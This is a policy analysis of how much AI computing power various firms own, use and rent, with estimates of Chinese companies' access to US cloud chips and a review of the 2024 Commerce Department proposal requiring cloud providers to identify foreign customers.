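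Even an accurate chip count would not be enough to calculate total FLOP, because how heavily the chips were used, and at what numerical precision, would still be unknown. For example, about 98% of CoreWeave's revenue comes from customers who have committed to buying capacity, so its revenue mostly reflects the chips they have reserved rather than how much they used them.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's ownership data avoids some of these problems by starting with chip sales. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from the manufacturers' revenue and reports of average prices. It then divides the chips among the companies that bought them.

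The main evidence about Nvidia, the largest manufacturer, is what it tells investors. In 2024 and 2025, it repeatedly said large cloud companies provided roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among companies. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024.

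Epoch AI then checks the results against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Meta would have been spending a smaller proportion of its budget on Nvidia chips while investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%.

The estimate for Oracle is less certain because few analysts cover its chip purchases. Its capital spending was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounted for 7% to 8% of Nvidia's sales in 2025, somewhat more than its capital spending alone would suggest, because Oracle leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of this spending goes on computing equipment.

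Epoch AI expresses uncertainty by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and recalculates the answer. This produces a range of results instead of a single number, but it can't correct for missing evidence. Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China, and it puts owners it can't estimate into a category called "Other", for which it has no comprehensive breakdown. That category would include most smaller cloud providers and companies with their own clusters.

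Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses computing power. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but around half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. That half includes both outside customers and Google's own models sold to businesses.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

Epoch AI's second dataset estimates how much compute five leading developers use, regardless of who owns it. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

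To convert power into chips, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI has, since newer ones do more calculations per watt. It assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling around that time, allowing for a delay between sale and installation.

A simplified version of the calculation uses two types of chip. An H100 needs about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server around it. Other computing equipment in the data centre adds an estimated 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model implies that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every newer Blackwell chip such as the GB200. Each megawatt therefore supports

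$$\frac{1.48 \times 1 + 1 \times 2.53}{(1.48 \times 1{,}453 + 1 \times 2{,}090)\ \text{W}} \times 10^{6}\ \text{W} \approx 945\ \text{H100-equivalents},$$

and 1,900 megawatts support about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older A100 chips and varies the uncertain inputs, gives a median of 1.74 million. The choice of chips makes a big difference. With only H100s the answer would have been 1.3 million, and with only GB200s it would have been 2.3 million.

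Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The interval is wide partly because OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatt figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it covers only the computing equipment, partly because a whole-facility figure would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

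Converting OpenAI's reported cloud spending at market prices gives an independent estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the two methods differ more, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, though the ranges overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they come directly from OpenAI and already refer to the end of the year, while spending has to be converted from an annual total.

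Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as another 25%. Whether those chips belong in the total is debatable, since OpenAI can't reassign them to training.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its rival looked. The memo's figure is also nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI is fairly confident that Anthropic had more than 1 million H100-equivalents, partly because Amazon's data centre in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000.

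### Compute outside the frontier laboratories

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some had not yet been installed. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running; if it took six, about 12 million were. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, or 20% to 30% of those running. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory may each have used roughly half of their parent company's chips, adding about 15%. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add as much as 5% more.

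The total reaches about half if every figure is at the top of its range, so the finding is likely but not certain. The Google and Meta figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI calls its 50% split a "first-pass guess" and can't cleanly separate frontier AI from work such as choosing which posts and adverts to show people. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world, so their share is probably larger now.

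Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest, but suggests it may be used by smaller developers of language models and companies running openly available models, or for image and video generation, biology, and recommendation systems. On the three-month assumption, that leaves more than 8 million H100-equivalents without a detailed account of who was using them. Anyone looking for large but little-known users of compute would want to look there. King uses Epoch AI's totals to set an upper limit on how much compute Chinese companies could be renting.

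### Samples of customers' bills

Private data firms have detailed information about some of these rentals. YipitData gets its figures from the software that businesses use to manage their cloud costs, and it covers more than $20 billion of cloud spending a year. YipitData says this includes over 9% of spending on AWS, 6% on Microsoft's Azure, 6% on Oracle's cloud and about 4% on Google Cloud. It can see which products and chips each customer in the sample used, and whether a bill rose because of higher prices or greater use.

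YipitData's sample is better evidence on prices than anything in the providers' accounts, and it could make the conversion from dollars to chips more accurate. It is much less useful for finding particular customers. At least 90% of spending on Azure, Oracle and Google Cloud is outside the sample, and there is no reason to think the businesses in it are typical. It includes only companies that use one of the cost-management tools, so anyone trying to hide a large rental could avoid those tools. Most of the data also isn't public, because YipitData sells the details to clients.

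### Customers below the threshold

Renting 16,384 H100s for 60 days, as in the earlier example of a training run of about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $47 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is 1.3% of CoreWeave's revenue for the September 2026 quarter. A customer could carry out several such runs at once at CoreWeave without reaching the 10% threshold, and could rent more than a million H100s from Microsoft all year without reaching it there. A government would be least likely to know already about customers of this size, whereas OpenAI announces many of its deals.

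Accounts also don't reliably show customers' nationality. Companies report revenue from individual foreign countries when it is large enough, but revenue from a Chinese group that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore may well be recorded as Singaporean. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use don't help, because they cover only five developers, all owned by US companies or based in the United States.

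The customer named in a provider's accounts may not be the end user. Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024, also resells neocloud capacity. Investors could see from CoreWeave's filing who was paying, but not whose models ran on the chips.

Nor do the accounts separate training from other uses. Epoch AI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI cover research, training and answering users' questions together.

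## Estimates of how much US computing power Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies can rent advanced US chips that they are not allowed to buy, and nobody outside the cloud industry knows how many they rent. In May 2026, King estimated the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because she found no provider that shares how many chips it rents to Chinese companies.

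The US government seems to have had no complete figure either. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

It is hard to tell how well export controls work without knowing how much US computing power Chinese companies rent. King notes that US licences reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. No such limit applied to rentals when she wrote. A single planned cluster in Malaysia would give ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s.

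### King's upper and lower bounds

To get her upper bound, King starts with Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. She then subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million. Cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own many of these, and the rest are in Epoch AI's "Other" category.

US frontier laboratories use about 5 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents, which leaves 11 million. King includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, to allow for the delay between sale and installation. Because the "Other" category includes companies that are not cloud providers, she sorts through it and estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent.

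The true figure for Chinese companies must be far below 9 million, because banks, drug companies, universities and other customers also rent chips. Cloud companies also use chips for their own products, such as Google's recommendation systems, and deducting frontier laboratories' use would not account for these. Showing how far below 9 million the figure is would require data on what everyone else rents.

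The lower bound of 670,000 comes from reports that particular Chinese companies are renting particular clusters. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. That seems too low for a best guess, since it leaves out any deals that journalists haven't found. It also may not be a strict minimum, because some reported deals are for clusters that are still being built, and King describes Chinese companies as renting, or about to rent, capacity in Malaysia.

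King calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could already be raising China's total by over 60%. If that refers to the 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, China's own stock would be about 1.1 million. The percentage depends heavily on whether that stock includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China acquired roughly 1.2 million more through legal purchases and domestic production. Renting 670,000 would add about 56% to the legal and domestic stock alone, or about 36% to a stock that includes smuggled chips.

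### ChinaTalk's count of chips

The newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the compute available to China, by different authors using different methods. For one, Aqib Zakaria counted chips from every source, including rentals. The table gives ChinaTalk's results in H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
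| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Remote access is the largest source and has the widest range in absolute terms. On these figures, rentals add about 56% to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China has at home.

Zakaria estimated remote access with a Monte Carlo simulation, the technique Epoch AI uses to estimate chip ownership. He gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The range for a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, affects the result most. He also included ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, using tender documents and other reports. He then scaled up the total to account for undiscovered rentals.

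ChinaTalk's multiplier accounts for undiscovered rentals, while King's lower bound includes only reported deals. This makes ChinaTalk's figure the more sensible central estimate, but the size of the multiplier is a guess, because evidence about undiscovered rentals would have to come from the providers. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would tell him.

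Estimates built from news reports can also change abruptly. Zakaria's simulation of smuggling in 2025 first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. After news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, he raised the lower limit, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000. A report about a large rental could similarly change the estimate for remote access.

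The 90% range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is too wide if the errors in the four estimates are independent. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and of the four high figures, but independent errors are unlikely to make all four estimates too low or all four too high.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. This argument is weak, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so an engineer's distance from the building matters little. Data-centre professionals told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies in fact train their models overseas and run the finished models at home, where weaker chips are good enough (the article appeared on the financial news site 华尔街见闻 as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). Zakaria's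 caution does apply to the total computing power rented, however, because a million H100-equivalents scattered over dozens of sites can't easily work on one model.

### ChinaTalk's count of workloads

In ChinaTalk's other estimate, Nick Corvino calculated how much compute China's AI industry needs. He started with inference and estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Operators need more chips than this to handle busy periods. Corvino assumed that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 for inference.

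ChinaTalk's estimate for training starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half because he thinks Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate their compute. He then estimated how many training runs large and small developers do, which gave a total of 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides about 2,336 hours, so China would need about 128,000 chips for training.

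Inference and training together require about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino then divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's whole stock of chips that is doing anything at a given moment:

$$\frac{558{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8\ \text{million H100-equivalents}.$$

This last step multiplies the estimate by five. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million (at 10%) down to 1.9 million (at 30%).

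The division also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. Corvino's 20% is supposed to cover idle training chips as well. Dividing only the compute in active use would avoid the overlap. Spread over a whole year, 298 million hours of training is equivalent to about 34,000 chips running continuously, so

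$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4\ \text{million H100-equivalents}.$$

That is half of Corvino's total, and less than the 1.8 million that Zakaria estimates China has without rentals. The 20% figure is too uncertain for the lower result to refute Zakaria's count, but the result does undermine the apparent agreement between Zakaria's and Corvino's estimates.

The two estimates are partly independent, because Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished and most of their inputs differ. But Corvino took his 20% from conversations and the range that other people commonly propose. Anyone who proposes such a percentage needs some idea of how many chips China has, so earlier estimates of that number may have influenced his figure. Corvino acknowledges that he and Zakaria could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

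His method can't measure rentals. Subtracting Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China from Corvino's full range of 1.9 to 5.6 million leaves anywhere from under 100,000 to 3.8 million for rentals. Corvino's estimate of 2.8 million leaves about 1 million, but the range is too wide for that to count as confirmation.

### Later estimates and the share inside the United States

Two research groups in Washington published estimates in late 2026. In October, the Institute for Progress estimated that China had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute expected remote access to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it made this forecast before the US government announced new restrictions in November.

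The Center for Technology and Statecraft followed in December with an estimate that separates rentals by location. According to Rogelberg, the center found that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The center expects the company to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

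At about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, ByteDance's share comes to 150,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 25,000 to 500,000. If ByteDance accounted for everything Chinese companies rent in the United States, their worldwide remote access would be roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents (150,000 divided by 0.13). If it accounted for just over half, the total would be nearly 2.3 million.

| Estimate | Date of the figure | H100-equivalents rented | Treatment of unknown rentals |
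|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | Spring 2026 | 670,000 | Leaves them out |
| ChinaTalk, chip count | Spring 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | Adds a multiplier |
| Institute for Progress, from ServerNews | 2026 | 1 million | Not stated |
| Center for Technology and Statecraft, calculated from Rogelberg | End of 2026 | 1.2–2.3 million | Not stated |
| King, upper bound | Chips sold by end of 2025 | 9 million | Assumes Chinese companies rent everything available |

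Four of the five figures are around 1 or 2 million, but they agree less than they seem to because Chinese rentals were growing quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were already renting 1 million H100-equivalents in the spring. If that is right, the Institute for Progress figure for the year looks low.

King and Zakaria also both rely on Epoch AI's data and on journalists' reports of Chinese companies' deals, especially in Southeast Asia. Both estimates would miss a large rental that no journalist has found, except to the extent that Zakaria's multiplier covers it. Because they share this evidence, the estimates confirm each other less strongly than two independent measurements would.

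The figure for US data centres is especially uncertain. Rogelberg also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects Chinese spending on compute in US data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 60,000 chips. The Malaysian cluster for ByteDance has 36,000 chips and is worth about $2.5 billion, or roughly $70,000 per chip. At that price, 60,000 chips would cost about $4 billion, and even 200,000 only $14 billion. Unless SemiAnalysis is counting buildings, or contracts that run for many years, one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

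Chinese companies can also legally build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article. A count of cloud customers would miss these data centres because no cloud provider would be involved.

The 13% covers only chips located in the US, but US companies also rent out chips in other countries. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance, for example, is in Malaysia. US cloud providers therefore probably have records of much more than 13% of China's remote access.

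Rogelberg notes that some of the US rentals may not go to Chinese laboratories, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

### Shenzhen University and Amazon

The estimates depend on individual rentals that somebody happened to find. For example, according to tender documents that Reuters reported on in August 2024, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account. The university bought the service through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology.

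This was a small rental. At $2 an hour, $28,000 would pay for 14,000 hours on an H100, enough to run eight H100s for about ten weeks. Even at full speed in 8-bit precision, they would perform only about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. An official looking for frontier training runs would have no reason to notice the rental.

Amazon's billing system would have recorded the account's usage, but whether Amazon knew about the university depends on how Yunda set up the account. If Yunda used its own name, Amazon might have seen only an intermediary. Yunda knew who its client was either way. The public tender document listed the university's name, the price and the types of chip, but not the purpose of the project.

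The rental was legal, because Amazon had not shipped any chips to China.

Shenzhen University was not the only case. Tan refers to eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought access to restricted US technology through the cloud. But searching tenders finds only organisations that have to publish them. A private company such as ByteDance can rent thousands of times as much compute without publishing a tender.

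### INF Tech and the Indonesian telephone company

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on a rental of Nvidia chips by INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker based in California and partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 server racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. Each rack held 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat installed them in a data centre in Jakarta for INF Tech to use.

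Nvidia knew it was selling to Aivres, and Aivres knew it was selling to Indosat. Either could have asked who would use the machines, but neither needed to bill INF Tech. Any export paperwork would have accurately named Indosat as the recipient. Indosat was in the best position to know about the rental, because INF Tech was its customer. Indosat could see how many chips INF Tech was using and could have asked what they were for.

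This rental was also legal at the time, because US rules allowed Aivres to sell the servers to an Indonesian company and the chips stayed in Indonesia. According to 华尔街见闻, as of August 2026 a Chinese company did not break US law merely by renting chips in Southeast Asia. It could break the law if it was on a US blacklist and had no licence, if it hid its real owner or gave the provider false documents, or if it moved the chips to China.

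No US cloud provider took part, so even a complete list of US cloud providers' customers would not have included INF Tech. To find INF Tech, the US government would have needed information from Indosat, or a condition of sale requiring Aivres to pass that information on.

INF Tech's cluster is about 5,800 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk gives this estimate a narrow range because the number of chips is confirmed, but the cluster is barely half a percent of the estimated total. The sizes of the largest clusters, which affect the total most, are much less certain.

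### ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is about sixteen times the size of INF Tech's. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with discovering that ByteDance was renting Blackwell chips through a company based in Malaysia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* identifies the company as Aolani and describes 500 racks with about 36,000 chips.

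Aolani previously had about $100 million of hardware, so the new $2.5 billion cluster would make it roughly 25 times larger. A company expanding that much for one customer knows who the customer is. Nvidia also had good reason to ask who it was, since a small buyer was suddenly ordering so much equipment. The arrangement was legal for the same reason as INF Tech's.

Oracle provides ByteDance's other large Malaysian cluster and knows how many chips it rents out. Outsiders have to estimate the cluster's size from reports about the site, which is why it adds so much uncertainty to ChinaTalk's total.

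Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, rents computing power in Japan. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents. The number of chips is much more useful than the price for estimating computing power. If the deal lasts three years, an analyst who knew only the price and assumed a rate of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent would estimate about 23,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 40% too few.

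In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote on social media that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. 华尔街见闻 reports that he described this as an attempt to get around export controls. Moonshot had already released the model by then. US officials evidently had some information about the cluster, but Kratsios did not make public how or when they got it.

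Public data on Southeast Asia's data centres isn't detailed enough to fill the gaps in these estimates. According to a survey cited by 华尔街见闻, contracted data-centre capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. At the 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt calculated earlier for OpenAI's mix of chips, China's estimated rentals of 1 million H100-equivalents would need a little over 1,000 megawatts. Johor alone would have room for that, but much of its capacity serves other customers or ordinary computing, and the survey total doesn't separate these uses.

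Nvidia's accounts don't help much with these estimates either. The company bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere. The billing address doesn't show which country the chips are in or who is renting them.

### The figure that would narrow the range most

The most useful figure from each cloud provider would be the number of H100-equivalents that customers with a Chinese ultimate parent have reserved on a given date. The count has to include all the provider's data centres worldwide, because those in the US provide only about 13% of China's remote access.

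Even incomplete reporting would lower King's upper bound. Suppose the largest providers hold 6 million of the 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent, and report that Chinese-owned customers have reserved 10% of that 6 million. The upper bound would fall from 9 million to 3.6 million, which is the 600,000 reserved from the largest providers plus the 3 million held by other providers, all of which Chinese companies could still be renting.

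Smaller providers would then be the main uncertainty. Zakaria considers Chinese access to neoclouds the least understood part of the subject. He has heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for capacity, but does not know how many agreed.

Knowing the size of Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor would probably do the most to improve the more realistic estimates of 1 to 2 million. It is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access, and Oracle could look it up.

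## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rule, which Commerce never finalised, would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep the records, and tell Commerce when a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model.

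### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It addressed foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them through the courts. The order calls for providers to verify who obtains an account and to keep records. Edwards (2021), in *Executive Order Seeks to Prevent Use of IaaS Cloud Services*, reported that Commerce had six months to develop the rules. Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021, received 21, and did not propose rules until 2024.

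In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added to Commerce's duties. Commerce now also had to make US providers ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities, and to require reports when a foreign person used a US provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

Commerce combined the two orders in one rule. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, asked Commerce to separate them because one order was about misuse of the cloud and the other mostly about legitimate customers. That was good advice because the two orders concern very different numbers of customers. Identity checks aimed at hackers have to cover almost every account, since a hacker may need only one cheap server, but only a few customers of any provider rent the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier developer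 needs.

### Who counts as foreign

A foreign customer is any customer that is not a "US person". US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese engineer living in California and the Texas subsidiary of a Mexican group are therefore both US persons.

The provider could still have to check the Texas subsidiary because of its owners. The draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. An account is exempt only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If one Mexican businesswoman owned the whole group, the provider would have to verify her identity.

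This definition works less well for groups with many shareholders. Because a beneficial owner has to be an individual, the draft does not expressly require the name of a parent company. If no individual owned 25% of a Chinese group, the provider would have to decide which individuals had "substantial control", and Commerce was still asking the public how to define that term.

The duties apply to any US person that offers infrastructure as a service, including US resellers, for rentals of any size. They also cover free trials and services that deliver web pages or look up web addresses. But Commerce stated that a US provider's foreign subsidiary is not a US provider. That could be a large gap, since AWS's customers in Mexico, for example, now contract with its Mexican company. The draft doesn't make clear whether such a subsidiary would count as a foreign reseller of its parent's services.

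### What providers would collect and keep

Each provider would need a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to collect:

- the customer's name, address and the places from which it will use the service
- for a company, the country whose law it is organised under and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
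- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access (a log that continues after sign-up).

Nothing on this list measures how much computing power the customer uses.

The provider would then verify the information, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer and its owners were. Commerce let each provider choose its methods. It decided not to require national identification numbers after commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. The program would also have to cover failed checks, including when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

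### Resellers and the yearly certificate

US resellers would have the same duties as other US providers, but could adopt the customer identification program of the company whose capacity they resold. A foreign reseller would need its own program, and the US provider would have to give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that the reseller was not following its program, and the reseller did not fix the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

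These provisions would have affected Shenzhen University's rental of Amazon computing power through Yunda Technology. If Yunda held the Amazon account and resold access, it would have been a foreign reseller and had to verify the university's identity. Yunda would then have had the university's name on file, available to an investigator, but neither Yunda nor Amazon would have had to send it to Commerce.

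Each year, providers would certify to Commerce that their programs met the standard. The certificate would include the number of infrastructure customers, a list of foreign resellers, details of foreign accounts the provider had failed to verify, and a description of how the provider detects large training runs. It would not list verified customers or the chip-hours they used.

Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification program if it had a good system for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce could also order providers to restrict or refuse accounts from a particular country or foreign person, after finding that the country or person was using US services for cyberattacks.

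### Reports on foreign training runs

The exemption did not cover the second part of the rule, the report on AI training. A provider would have to file this report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks.

Under the proposal, knowledge would include awareness that something was highly probable. Commerce could infer knowledge if a provider consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided them, as in the export rules. A provider that let a foreign company reserve tens of thousands of AI chips and deliberately avoided asking why would risk Commerce inferring that it knew the purpose.

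Commerce gave examples of what it wanted reported. In one, a US company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, a training run seems too modest to report at first, but later changes give the provider reason to believe the model will qualify.

The provider would have 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned of it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to tell its US provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The report would contain the identity details from the sign-up list and the following facts about the training run:

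- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- how the customer protects the finished model, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

The draft did not settle which models the reporting duty would cover. It listed abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up access, and spreading disinformation, and left the technical conditions to later notices. Commerce suggested that one condition might be the compute used in training. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) that Commerce had not issued those conditions by the time comments were due, so people had to comment without knowing which models were covered.

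### One customer from sign-up to report

Rowan is an invented software company in Singapore. Its Singaporean founder owns 60%, a Chinese investor owns 30%, and its staff own the rest. In March it opens an account with Northgate, the US provider from the earlier example.

Northgate collects Rowan's details and verifies the identities of the company, the founder and the investor. If the investor had owned 20% and had no substantial control, Northgate would not have needed to ask about him. At its next yearly certification, Northgate includes Rowan in the number of customers it reports.

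On 3 June Rowan signs a contract for 40,000 H100s for 90 days, to train a language model. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the training run would take

$$40{,}000 \times 7.776\times10^{6} \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 1.2\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

If Commerce had set its threshold at 10²⁶, as BSA recommended, Northgate would have to report by 18 June. If training began in July, Commerce would know about the run before it started. The draft doesn't explicitly require a chip count, but Commerce could estimate one from the other figures by assuming a precision and a utilisation.

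After the training run ends, Rowan keeps the cluster for a year to serve its users. That doesn't require another report, because the model is no longer being trained.

| Fact | Recorded by Northgate | Sent to Commerce automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's name and main owners | Yes | Only with the training report |
| The 10²⁶ FLOP training run | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, within 15 days |
| A year of serving users | Yes, as chip-hours | No |
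| Rowan's total use of compute | Yes, at Northgate only | No |
| The same training run by a US-owned customer | Yes, as chip-hours | No |

Rowan could also have split the training between Northgate and a second provider. Each would have supplied about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold, and might not have known about the other. If either had learned that its chips were part of a larger run, it would probably have had to report under the "could result" wording.

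The rule would not have revealed the total computing power that Chinese-owned customers have reserved from each provider, which is the figure that would most improve estimates of Chinese rentals. Commerce would have received separate reports on large training runs, but nothing on the chips that ByteDance might rent for video recommendations. The rule would not have covered a rental like INF Tech's in Jakarta at all, because an Indonesian company owned the chips and operated them in Indonesia.

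### Checking everyone to find the foreign customers

Commerce received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman's *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Cloud companies and their trade associations mostly objected that the identity checks would be expensive and would not stop hackers.

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argues that a provider can find its foreign customers only by checking all of them. The trade association also thinks this would exceed Commerce's powers, because the emergency law behind the rule does not cover purely domestic transactions. Commerce wrote in the draft's introduction that providers would not have to verify US customers' identities. But the draft rule requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, and it exempts an account once the provider has verified that claim.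 The association has the better argument on this point, since a foreign hacker would claim to be American.

The Center for Democracy & Technology worried that providers would hold copies of Americans' passports and green cards, including those of journalists and dissidents. It reasoned that a driver's licence could not prove someone was a US person, because foreign visitors can get one. The group overlooked that the definition also includes anyone located in the United States, so proof of residence might often have been enough. Its proposal to name the acceptable documents and require providers to destroy their copies after the check is sensible either way.

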